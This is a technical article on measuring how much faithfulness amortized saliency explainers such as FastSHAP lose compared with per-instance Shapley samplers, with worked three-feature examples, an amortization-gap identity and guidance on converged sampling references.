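# Measuring the Faithfulness Cost of Amortized versus Per-Instance Saliency Explanations

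## Background on one-pass and per-input explanations

A saliency explanation, also called an attribution, scores each part of an input by how much it matters to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The parts may be columns in a table, tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, or square regions of an image. For an image classifier, the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the image.

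Researchers can compute such scores in two ways. A per-input explainer queries the model on many altered copies of each input, using sampling or optimization, and derives the scores from the outputs. An amortized, or one-pass, explainer is a separate neural network trained once on many inputs. It then produces a full set of scores for each input in a single forward pass. Once trained, it is orders of magnitude faster than a per-input explainer, which matters when predictions must be explained in real time or by the million. Whether its scores are worse is harder to say, because that depends on what makes a set of scores good.

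### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness, or how well it reflects what the model's output depends on, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. Researchers often conflate the two. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on a reason that played no part in the forecast and has no way of noticing.

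Human ratings measure only plausibility, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people at a task does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its predictions.

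Experimenters can test a saliency score by erasing words from the input. Erasing a word with a high score should change the model's output, and erasing a word with a score near zero should not. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this test and the assumption behind it, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. Measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and conclusions can differ across tasks and models, so any measured loss of faithfulness is relative to the test used.

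### What it means to remove a feature

Removal is also how most saliency methods compute their scores. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found the same principle in 26 methods and traced it to an ordinary kind of causal reasoning, in which people judge what something contributed by asking what would have happened without it.

The practical trouble is that most models cannot run with an input missing. A loan model that expects an age needs some number in the age column. So every method needs two devices. A mask is a vector that says which features of the input to keep and which to remove. A value function is a rule v(S) that gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are kept, and it thereby fixes what "removed" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common rules, for a model f and an input x:

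- **Single reference:** v(S) = f(x with every feature outside S set to a fixed value). The applicant's age becomes, say, 40.
- **Marginal:** v(S) = the average of f when the features outside S come from a reference distribution, regardless of what is in S. The age becomes that of a randomly drawn applicant, many times over.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average of f over inputs that agree with x on the features in S. The age now comes only from applicants who match this one in everything else.

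The marginal and conditional rules agree only when the features are statistically independent. Otherwise they give different scores for the same model and input, and neither is wrong. If a one-pass network is trained under one rule and compared with a sampling method that uses the other, the two will disagree even if each applies its own rule perfectly. Disagreement between explanation methods is common. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

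### Shapley values in a game with three features

Once v is fixed, an explanation method must still reduce its many values to one score per feature. The following value function, for a model with three features, illustrates the difficulty.

| Features kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Feature 3 never changes the output. Features 1 and 2 add 0.4 and 0.2 separately but 0.9 together, so 0.3 of the output appears only when both are present.

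Removing one feature at a time from the full input gives scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0. These add up to 1.2, more than the 0.9 to be explained, because they count the joint 0.3 twice. Adding one feature at a time to the empty input gives scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which leave out the joint 0.3.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, averages over everything in between. For d features the score of feature i is

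φᵢ = Σ wₛ · [v(S and i) − v(S)], with wₛ = 1 / (d × the number of sets of size |S| without i),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. With d = 3, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one feature, and 1/3 for the set of two.

For feature 1:

- joining the empty set: 1/3 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.1333
- joining {2}: 1/6 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.1167
- joining {3}: 1/6 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.0667
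- joining {2, 3}: 1/3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.2333

The total is 0.55. For feature 2, the differences for the empty set, {1}, {3} and {1, 3} are 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Applying the same weights gives 0.0667 + 0.0833 + 0.0333 + 0.1667 = 0.35. For feature 3, every difference is zero, so its score is 0.

The Shapley values are 0.55, 0.35 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the whole change in output from the empty input to the full one, and each of the two cooperating features gets half of the joint 0.3. Covert and colleagues list four properties that together only this rule satisfies: the scores sum to the total, features with identical contributions get identical scores, a feature that contributes nothing gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. These properties concern only how the scores are computed from a given v, so they hold even when v is badly chosen.

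### Computing an explanation for one input

Shapley values are easy to calculate exactly for three features, which have eight subsets, but an image cut into a 14 by 14 grid has 196 regions and about 10⁵⁹ subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general. This means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the general case and most computer scientists expect none to exist, so practical methods estimate the values.

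Permutation sampling uses a second definition of the Shapley value, as an average over feature orderings. For each ordering, the features are added one by one to the empty input, and each is credited with the change it causes.

| Order of adding | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
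| 2, 3, 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |

The sampler draws some orderings at random and averages over them. Each ordering requires d + 1 evaluations of the value function. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining time-series models, gives the same count for its own sampler. A single ordering can be badly misleading, because half of those in the table rank feature 2 above feature 1. The error shrinks slowly as more orderings are added. In this game, the estimate for feature 1 has a standard deviation of 0.15/√n after n random orderings, so the typical error is 0.015 after 100 orderings, and halving it takes 400.

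KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), gets at the same quantity by regression. It looks for the scores whose sums best reproduce v. Formally, it minimizes the weighted average over subsets S of

( v(S) − v(none) − the sum of φᵢ over the features i in S )²,

subject to the scores summing to v(all) − v(none). The weight on a subset of size k is proportional to (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. Over all subsets with those weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP samples a limited number of subsets and solves the regression on those.

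In the three-feature game, the six subsets that are neither empty nor full carry equal weight, and the solution is again 0.55, 0.35 and 0. Its predictions are off by 0.15 on four of the six subsets, for a mean squared error of 0.015. For feature 1 alone, for example, it predicts 0.55, but v is 0.4. Even this exact explanation has some error because a sum of separate scores cannot express the interaction between features 1 and 2, and no other scores with the required sum do better.

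The other per-input approach searches for a single mask instead of averaging. Meaningful Perturbations, which Fong and Vedaldi published in 2017, looks for a small set of image regions whose removal severely degrades the prediction. In the notation of Covert and colleagues, it chooses the removed set S to minimize v(everything except S) + λ|S|, where λ is the penalty per removed feature. In practice, mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1 so that the optimizer can adjust them gradually, and the objective includes further penalties. In the three-feature game, it is best to remove features 1 and 2 when λ is 0.1, but only feature 1 when λ is 0.3. Finding this mask is a different problem from computing Shapley values, so feature 2 can drop out of the mask as λ rises while its Shapley value stays at 0.35.

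### Training a network to explain in one pass

One-pass explainers differ mainly in what their builders train them on.

The most direct way to train a one-pass explainer is to fit it to explanations that a per-input method has already computed. CXPlain (Schwab and Karlen, 2019), an early example, uses as targets the change in the model's loss when each feature is set to zero. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes this approach for Shapley values in text classification. A sampling estimator first computes reference scores for a training set of texts. A network based on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, then learns to output one score per token, with a squared-error loss against those references. Explaining a new text takes one inference with this network and no queries to the explained model. The approach works with any attribution method, but the training targets must be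 computed first, and the network may learn their biases.

A builder can do without targets by training the network directly on the per-input objective. Dabkowski and Gal's Masking Model (2017) is an early example for images. Their network outputs a mask, and the explained classifier scores both the kept and removed parts of the image. Training rewards small masks that keep the predicted class recognizable in the kept part and leave little evidence of it in the removed part. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to KernelSHAP's regression loss, and *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains directly on the scores commonly used to grade saliency maps. The explained model stays fixed throughout, and the training signal comes from its outputs on masked inputs. A loss above zero doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is bad,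 since even perfect Shapley values leave a loss of 0.015 in the three-feature game.

Joint training changes what does the scoring. L2X, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, trains two networks at once: a selector that picks a few features of each input, and a new predictor that receives only those features and has to predict the target. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the general objective as the expected value of

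log q(y | x masked by s) − λR(s),

where s is the selector's mask, q is the predictor's probability for the target y, and R is a penalty on the number of selected features. Training adjusts both networks to raise this quantity. The predictor gets used to masked inputs, which the original model never did. On the other hand, it meets only the masks that this one selector produces, and nothing in the objective stops the pair from adapting to each other.

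### What the speed costs

A sampling explainer runs the model from a few hundred to several thousand times on each input. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares running times on the Adult census dataset, which has 13 features. SHAP with 4,000 permutations took 0.99 seconds per input, while CoRTX, a one-pass explainer, took 0.00015 seconds, making it about 6,600 times faster. CoRTX's error against the true Shapley values was roughly three times as large, at 0.007 compared with 0.0021 for SHAP. The speed advantage was smaller against SHEAR, a faster per-input method in the same comparison, which reached an error of 0.0019 in 0.014 seconds, about 94 times CoRTX's running time.

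A one-pass explainer must be trained before it can be used. In the FastSHAP experiments, KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the one-pass network took 694 minutes to train and 0.04 minutes to explain them. At those rates, the network takes less total time than KernelSHAP once there are more than about 1,500 images to explain. On Imagenette, where training took 146 minutes and KernelSHAP was slower, the threshold is about 135 images. KernelSHAP ran at its software's default settings, and a different sample count would change both thresholds. Each new model also requires a newly trained explainer, a limitation Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. Training requires representative data, which may be unavailable for a proprietary model.

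It is less clear whether amortization must reduce faithfulness. Chuang and colleagues expect that it may, since a shared network learns general patterns across explanations and isn't optimized for each input. Jethani and colleagues prove that an ideal FastSHAP network, with enough data and capacity and with scores constrained to sum correctly, outputs exact Shapley values. These views are compatible because real networks fall short of that ideal, probably by a different amount on each input. The shortfall relative to the best explanation available under the same objective is called the amortization gap.

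## Defining the gap to be measured

An evaluator who wants to measure the gap first has to choose an objective. Let h(a; x) be a number that grades an explanation a of the input x, where lower is better. It could be KernelSHAP's regression loss, or the penalized output that Meaningful Perturbations minimizes. If the one-pass explainer outputs â(x), and a*(x) is the best explanation of that input under h, then

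amortization gap at x = h(â(x); x) − h(a*(x); x).

Each input has its own gap, which also depends on h because different objectives usually have different best explanations. A network can be nearly optimal under KernelSHAP's loss and poor under a mask objective it wasn't trained on.

### Origins in variational inference

The term comes from research on variational autoencoders, models that generate data such as images from a short vector of hidden variables. Training one requires inferring which hidden vectors could have produced each image. The exact distribution over those vectors is intractable, so an encoder network outputs an approximation, typically the mean and variance of a Gaussian. Optimizing the mean and variance separately for every image is also possible, but much slower.

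Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the encoder's error into two parts. The approximation gap is the error that remains when the best possible Gaussian is fitted to the true distribution, and the amortization gap is the additional error from using the encoder's Gaussian instead. To find the best Gaussian, they ignored the encoder's output and optimized the mean and variance for each image separately until the fit stopped improving. This was slow enough that they used only 1,000 images from each of the two easier datasets and 100 from the hardest. The gaps below are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information.

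| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Explanations have both kinds of gap too. In the three-feature game from the previous section, even exact Shapley values have a loss of 0.015. This loss is an approximation gap, and only the loss above it is due to amortization.

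The analogy is looser in one respect, because an autoencoder's generator trains alongside its encoder, while an explainer trained for a fixed model has a fixed target. Cremer and colleagues found that the generator adapts to make the Gaussian approximation fit better. Joint training, as in L2X, gives up the advantage of a fixed target.

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, treats encoders, robot controllers and many other systems as solving the same problem: predicting the minimizer of an objective that varies with the input. His evaluation code records the objective for the network's predictions, then runs a gradient optimizer from scratch on the same inputs and compares the two. An evaluator of explanations would do the same. For a batch of 1,024 digit images, the encoder took 0.4 milliseconds and the optimizer needed 8 seconds to reach the same quality. Amos also warns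 that when the objective is a neural network, direct optimization may find a solution that scores well without being good. This is a known problem with masks optimized for each input.

### An exact identity for Shapley values

For KernelSHAP's regression loss, the gap is a multiple of the squared distance to the true Shapley values. To show this, we rescale the subset weights to sum to one and treat them as the probabilities of a random kept set S. Let φ* be the Shapley values, φ any other scores with the correct sum, and eᵢ = φᵢ − φ*ᵢ the error on feature i. The errors sum to zero because φ and φ* have the same sum.

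On any subset, the residual of φ is the residual r of φ* minus the total error of the kept features. Squaring and averaging gives

loss(φ) = loss(φ*) − 2 E[r · Σ eᵢ] + E[(Σ eᵢ)²],

where the sums run over the features in S.

The middle term is zero. It is the first-order change in the loss on moving from φ* toward φ, and φ* already minimizes the loss among scores with the correct sum. To simplify the last term, let p₁ be the probability that S contains a given feature, and p₂ the probability that it contains two given features. Expanding the square gives p₁ times the sum of the eᵢ², plus p₂ times the sum of eᵢeⱼ over all ordered pairs of different features. The errors add up to zero, so that second sum is minus the sum of the eᵢ². Therefore

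loss(φ) − loss(φ*) = (p₁ − p₂) · Σ eᵢ²,

where the sum now runs over all features.

With three features, S is one of six equally likely subsets. Three of them contain feature 1, and one contains both 1 and 2, so the constant is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. Suppose a one-pass explainer outputs (0.45, 0.40, 0.05) in the earlier game, where the Shapley values are (0.55, 0.35, 0). The errors are −0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so the squared distance is 0.0100 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.015. The identity multiplies this by 1/3, which gives an excess loss of 0.005. Direct computation confirms this, since the explainer's squared residuals on the six subsets average 0.020 and the loss of the exact Shapley values is 0.015 (equal to the squared distance only by coincidence).

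*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) shows that the constant for d features is 1/(2H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) derives the same constant for a later one-pass explainer. The constant is about 0.085 for an image with 196 regions, so an excess loss of 0.001 means a squared distance of about 0.012. Covert, Kim and Lee state the result as an upper bound on the average distance, but the relation is exact for squared distance.

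One limit on the use of the identity is that the optimal loss is usually unknown. When Covert, Kim and Lee compared explainer architectures on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the test losses ranged from 4.318 to 4.351. The ranking is informative because the optimal loss cancels when one architecture's loss is subtracted from another's. But these numbers are not enough to work out how much of the 4.318 is amortization gap and how much is loss that exact Shapley values would also have.

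The scores must also have the correct sum. In the three-feature game, the scores (0.49, 0.29, −0.06) add up to 0.72 instead of 0.9, and their loss is 0.006, below the 0.015 of the exact Shapley values. An evaluator who overlooked the sum would report a negative gap. Spreading the missing 0.18 equally over the three features corrects the sum and here gives exactly (0.55, 0.35, 0). Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves scores further from the true Shapley values. They left it out of their image experiments, so anyone comparing losses there should apply it first.

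### Gap, distance and faithfulness score

Papers on one-pass explainers report three different quantities as a loss of quality, and these can give conflicting results. For example, a model might output 0.6 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 0.2 if feature 3 is present. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, and the Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2), but a one-pass explainer might output (0.25, 0.25, 0.30).

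- **Gap in the objective:** the errors are −0.05, −0.05 and 0.10, so the squared distance is 0.015 and the excess loss is 0.005.
- **Distance to the reference explanation:** the square root of 0.015, or about 0.12.
- **Difference in a separate faithfulness score:** suppose the score is the output that remains after removing the top-ranked feature, where lower is better. The Shapley values put feature 1 or 2 on top, and removing either leaves 0.8 because the other one takes over. The one-pass explainer puts feature 3 on top, and removing it leaves 0.6. The one-pass explainer wins by 0.2.

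A distance is never negative, and neither is the gap if a* is a true optimum, because no allowed explanation has a lower h. The faithfulness difference can have either sign, because minimizing h doesn't guarantee that a* does well on a different score. The difference can also be zero when the gap isn't. In the earlier game, (0.45, 0.40, 0.05) ranks the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values, so any score that depends only on the ranking is the same for both.

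A negative gap therefore points to a fault in the measurement. The reference may have the wrong sum, or its optimizer may have stopped early or settled in a poor local optimum. Amos notes that a network can do better than a gradient optimizer on hard objectives, because it draws on what it learned from other inputs. Even then, the true optimum is at least as good as the network's output.

Distance from the optimum also does not determine the gap for objectives other than the Shapley loss. Amos illustrates this with two predictions that are equally far from the optimum but have very different objective values. The same can happen with mask objectives. In the earlier game with a penalty of 0.1 per removed feature, the best mask removes features 1 and 2 and scores 0.2. Removing only feature 1 or only feature 2 changes one entry of that mask, but the scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so the gaps are 0.1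 and 0.3. For masks, an evaluator should therefore report the gap and not just the number of mismatched entries.

### Where the gap comes from

The simplest way to measure the whole gap on one input is to treat the network's scores for that input as free variables and continue minimizing h from there. Any improvement is part of the gap, and it equals the whole gap if the search reaches the optimum. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes the same step as a way to close the gap in autoencoders. The Shapley loss has a single optimum, so the starting point does not matter. For masks, it is safer to run a second search from a neutral start and keep the better result.

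Fine-tuning shows how large the gap is but not why it exists. Four more tests, each changing one thing, help separate the causes.

| Possible source | Test |
|---|---|
| The network is too small to represent the best explanations | Train a larger one on the same data and objective, and see whether the gap on training inputs shrinks |
| Training stopped too early or went badly | Train the same architecture for longer, or from different initial weights |
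| The training targets are biased | Average many independent targets for the same input and compare the average with the reference |
| The network generalizes poorly | Compare the average gap on training inputs with the average gap on held-out inputs |

The clearest evidence on network size comes from an experiment in which Cremer and colleagues froze a trained generator to keep the target fixed, then fitted a new encoder with no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats, while the approximation gap was 1.91. When they retrained whole autoencoders with wider encoders, the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST fell from 4.22 to 3.09, but this is weaker evidence because the generator also changed.

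In Covert and colleagues' comparison of architectures, a vision transformer that started from the fine-tuned classifier reached a test loss of 4.318, while one trained from scratch reached 4.341. The two were probably about the same size, so the difference more likely comes from how well training went than from what the network could represent.

If the network learns from explanations estimated by a low-compute per-input method, its targets may be biased. Random errors in the targets tend to average out over many inputs, but systematic errors do not. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained networks on estimates from three Shapley samplers. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling worked well, while SGD-Shapley, which has a substantial bias, gave poor results. A larger network or longer training would not fix this, because the network would only fit the wrong targets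 more closely.

A larger encoder can generalize worse. During training, Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps on 100 training images and 100 validation images from Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap was about the same on both sets, but the encoder overfitted, and a larger encoder did badly on the validation images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends deliberately restricting the encoder's capacity. One-pass explainers may be less prone to overfitting, since Covert and colleagues report that their Shapley networks also worked on images outside the training set. Still, an evaluator who measures the gap only on training inputs could choose a larger network that does worse on new ones.

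### A paired comparison

To attribute a difference to amortization, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same, including the model, the inputs, the value function, and the grouping of pixels or tokens into features. The grouping matters because it defines the players in the Shapley game. It also changes the constant in the identity, so an excess loss of 0.001 means a larger squared distance with 196 regions than with 49.

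The loss is usually an average over sampled subsets, so evaluating both explanations on the same subsets removes much of the noise from the comparison. Covert and colleagues fix a set of inputs and subsets in advance to compute their validation loss. The reference explanation should be fitted on different subsets. Otherwise it would overfit the evaluation subsets, which would make its loss too low and the gap look too large.

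For each input, the evaluator subtracts one result from the other and keeps the sign. If an explainer is 0.1 better on half the inputs and 0.1 worse on the rest, the average difference is zero, but taking absolute values would make it look 0.1 worse. Setting negative gaps to zero also biases the average upward and hides the inputs on which the reference failed.

The mean gap does not show how the gap is spread across inputs. A mean of 0.005 could come from a gap of 0.005 on every input, or from a gap of 0.5 on one input in a hundred and none on the rest. Amos suggests that where checking a solution takes little computation, a system can flag the inputs that the network solved badly and solve them again with a standard method. This is useful when bad cases are rare, as in the second example. The median and the 95th and 99th percentiles show which situation applies, although with 1,000 inputs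 only ten lie above the 99th percentile.

Uncertainty in the measured gap comes from both the choice of inputs and the training of the explainer. Resampling inputs accounts for the first source, as long as each input's two results stay paired. Accounting for the second requires training the explainer several times with different random seeds. Suppose the per-input differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 over 1,000 inputs, and the average difference varies between five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error is 0.0032 from the inputs and 0.0045 from the runs, or about 0.0055 combined. Adding inputs would reduce only the first part, so an evaluator with one trained network and a million inputs could report a very narrow interval that excludes the next training run's result.

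Changing the removal rule along with the explainer can distort the comparison more than any of this. Jethani and colleagues' FastSHAP image experiments show by how much, because they include KernelSHAP under two removal rules. One sets removed regions to zero. The other, which FastSHAP was trained under, uses a surrogate model, a copy of the classifier trained to handle masked inputs. They scored each explanation by how often predictions still agreed with the original classifier as the top-ranked regions were removed (exclusion, lower is better) or added (inclusion, higher is better). In the table, positive numbers favor FastSHAP.

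| Test | Against KernelSHAP with regions set to zero | Against KernelSHAP with FastSHAP's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, exclusion | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, inclusion | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Imagenette, exclusion | +0.17 | +0.10 |
| Imagenette, inclusion | +0.02 | −0.03 |

Nearly half of FastSHAP's apparent lead on CIFAR-10 exclusion came from the difference in removal rules. On Imagenette inclusion, matching the rules turned a small lead into a small deficit. The matched column still doesn't isolate the effect of amortization, because KernelSHAP may not have converged. Its default for 196 regions is 2,440 samples, but Covert and colleagues found that it needed more than 100,000 to converge on vision transformers. FastSHAP's remaining lead on exclusion may therefore partly reflect sampling noise in KernelSHAP's scores.

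The reverse experiment keeps the type of explainer fixed and varies only the rule. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, trained one-pass explainers for eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets about financial and health risks. Their deletion score measures how quickly a model's confidence falls as its top-ranked features are removed, and lower scores are better. It averaged 0.11 when removed features were set to zero and 0.19 when they were set to their means. The standard errors were 0.08 and 0.13, so the difference could be noise. Under the zero rule, the one-pass explainer's top feature matched that of a KernelSHAP reference in 90% of cases, which suggests approximation error was fairly small there. An evaluator who compared a one-pass explainer under one of these rules with a sampler under the other could easily mistake a difference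 of 0.08 for a loss of faithfulness caused by amortization.

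## Distance to a converged sampling reference

Whether a squared distance of 0.015 from the Shapley values is small depends on the size of the scores and on how accurately a sampler could compute them with a reasonable amount of work. The matching budget expresses this distance more usefully, as the number of model evaluations a sampling method needs to become as accurate as the one-pass explainer.

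### Finding the matching budget

An evaluator can find the matching budget in five steps, keeping the value function the same throughout:

1. Pick a few hundred held-out inputs and run a sampler on each until its scores barely change. These scores are the reference explanations.
2. Run the sampler a second time with new random draws, to see how much noise the reference still contains.
3. Compute the one-pass explainer's average squared error against the reference. Also compute its average rank correlation, which is 1 when two explanations put the features in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.
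4. Run the sampler again at a series of smaller budgets and plot its average squared error against the number of model evaluations.
5. Draw the one-pass explainer's error as a horizontal line. The sampler's curve crosses it at the matching budget.

In the three-feature game, the attributions from a single random ordering are each off by 0.15 for features 1 and 2 and exact for feature 3, so the squared error is 2 × 0.15² = 0.045. Averaging m independent orderings reduces the expected squared error to 0.045/m. The one-pass output (0.45, 0.40, 0.05) from the previous section has a squared error of 0.015, which equals the expected error from averaging three orderings.

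Three orderings take 12 model evaluations, or 8 if the sampler reuses the model's outputs for the empty and full inputs. Papers should specify which count they use when they report a budget. Eight evaluations would also be enough to cover every subset of three features and compute the exact Shapley values, so the matching budget only becomes informative in larger games.

Rank correlation can lead to a very different conclusion. The one-pass output ranks the features correctly, so its rank correlation is 1. An estimate from three random orderings has a 1 in 8 chance of placing feature 2 above feature 1, which lowers the correlation to 0.5, so its expected correlation is about 0.94. More orderings bring the expected correlation closer to 1, but no finite number makes it equal to the one-pass explainer's.

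The matching budget also depends on the sampler. Antithetic sampling pairs each ordering with its reverse. In the three-feature game, feature 1 gets 0.4 in one ordering of the pair and 0.7 in the other, so averaging a single pair gives the exact answer. One pair is enough only because the game has no interactions among three or more features, but pairing usually helps on real models too. An evaluator who compares a one-pass explainer with the plainest sampler will report a larger matching budget than one who uses the best available sampler.

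Averages can also hide large differences between inputs. Suppose the sampler's error with m orderings is 0.045/m on every input, while the one-pass explainer's error is 0.001 on half of them and 0.029 on the rest. The one-pass explainer's average error is 0.015, so the matching budget is again three orderings. But it is as accurate as 45 orderings on the easy half and less accurate than two on the hard half.

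### Checking that the reference has converged

If a sampler is unbiased, the expected squared distance between two independent runs is twice the expected squared error of either run. Half the observed squared distance, averaged over inputs, therefore estimates the noise in the reference. This noise also inflates the one-pass explainer's measured error. In the three-feature game, where the true error is 0.015, the measured error averages 0.01545 with a reference built from 100 orderings and 0.030 with one built from three.

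If the reference comes from the same sampler, the ratio of its noise to the one-pass explainer's error equals the matching budget divided by the reference budget. Keeping that ratio below 5% requires a reference budget at least 20 times the matching budget. An evaluator won't know the matching budget in advance, but can check the ratio afterward and extend the reference run if it is too high.

The sampler's error curve needs random draws separate from those in the reference run. If the evaluator reuses the first m of the reference run's M orderings, the expected measured error is 0.045 × (1/m − 1/M) instead of 0.045/m. With M = 6, the sampler's measured error at three orderings would be half its true error on average, and the matching budget would be too low.

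Repeated runs of a biased sampler can agree closely on the wrong answer, so comparing two different estimators is a better test for bias. In permutation sampling, the credits in every ordering add up to the full change in output by construction, so a correct sum does not show that the scores have converged. For example, the single ordering that gives (0.4, 0.5, 0) has the correct sum of 0.9 but ranks the features wrongly.

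Published references vary a lot in quality. Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with one million samples for each 196-region image, while *GRAIL* uses 128 orderings per signal. In a test on one synthetic signal, the ranking of regions from 128 orderings had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the longest run, but the remaining noise was about 14% of the average score. A reference this noisy is good enough for rankings, but less so for measuring a small squared error.

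### How far off an unconverged reference can be

For most models the true Shapley values are unknown, so we can't measure the exact error of a short sampling run. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) studies an exception: models whose value function is a product with one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. These include some kernel methods, some survival models and decision trees.

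In the simplest case, v(S) is the product of factors uⱼ over the features in S, and v(none) = 1. Imagine including each feature other than i independently with probability t. The expected product is then the product of (1 − t + t·uⱼ) over those features. Averaging over all t between 0 and 1 weights the subsets exactly as the Shapley formula does, which gives

φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) · ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt, with the product over all j other than i.

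With two features and factors 2 and 3, the formula gives φ₁ = ∫(1 + 2t) dt = 2 and φ₂ = 2 · ∫(1 + t) dt = 3. These add up to 5, the difference between v(all) = 6 and v(none) = 1.

The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical rule, integrates it exactly from its values at about d/2 points, and far fewer points usually give a very small error. Mohammadi and colleagues also derive an error bound that can be used to calculate in advance how many points a given tolerance needs.

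They used these near-exact values to grade two samplers, KernelSHAP and the permutation-based SamplingSHAP, on text classifiers with 5,000 word features. Each sampler was set to 1,000 samples. The test covered 20 texts from each of four datasets, and every method used the same model and the same 30 background texts. The table gives the median, over texts, of the largest error on any feature as a share of the text's largest score.

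| Dataset | KernelSHAP | SamplingSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 26% | 54% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 12% | 38% |
| SMS spam | 43% | 85% |
| Emotion | 10% | 16% |

If an evaluator used the KernelSHAP run on SMS spam as a reference, a perfect one-pass explainer would typically appear wrong by 43% of the largest score on at least one word. The evaluator would mistake this sampling noise for amortization error. SMS spam is a hard case for a sampler because it has 5,000 features, even though most of those words are absent from any given text. With 1,000 samples, the estimates would be much more accurate on a table with 12 columns.

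Exact algorithms can also fail numerically. When Mohammadi and colleagues ran several established tree explainers on random forests up to 100 levels deep, rounding errors grew until the scores missed the required sum by about 10⁹ or more. Checking the sum detects this kind of failure, but not sampling noise.

Models like these are a good starting point for an evaluator. If a one-pass explainer does badly against exact values on a kernel classifier, sampling noise can't be the reason.

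### FastSHAP on tabular data

FastSHAP trains a network to output Shapley values without using precomputed Shapley values as targets. Its training loss is KernelSHAP's regression loss averaged over inputs and classes, with the network's output replacing the scores that KernelSHAP fits separately for each input. Each training step samples inputs and subsets of their features. For each subset, it compares the sum of the features' scores with how much the model's output changes when those features are added to an empty input, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

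A single subset carries little information. In the three-feature game, the subset {1, 2} shows only that the scores of features 1 and 2 should add up to about 0.9. The constraints from many subsets together determine all the scores. To make individual steps less noisy, Jethani and colleagues use 32 to 64 subsets per input in their tabular experiments and pair each subset with its complement.

They enforce the correct sum with the correction from the previous section, which spreads the missing amount equally over the d features. This shift is perpendicular to the remaining error, so by Pythagoras' theorem it reduces the squared error by exactly (missing amount)²/d.

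The timing of the correction makes a large difference. The table gives the average distance (not squared) to converged KernelSHAP values.

| When the sum is corrected | Census | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| During training and when explaining | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |
| Only when explaining | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| Never | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |

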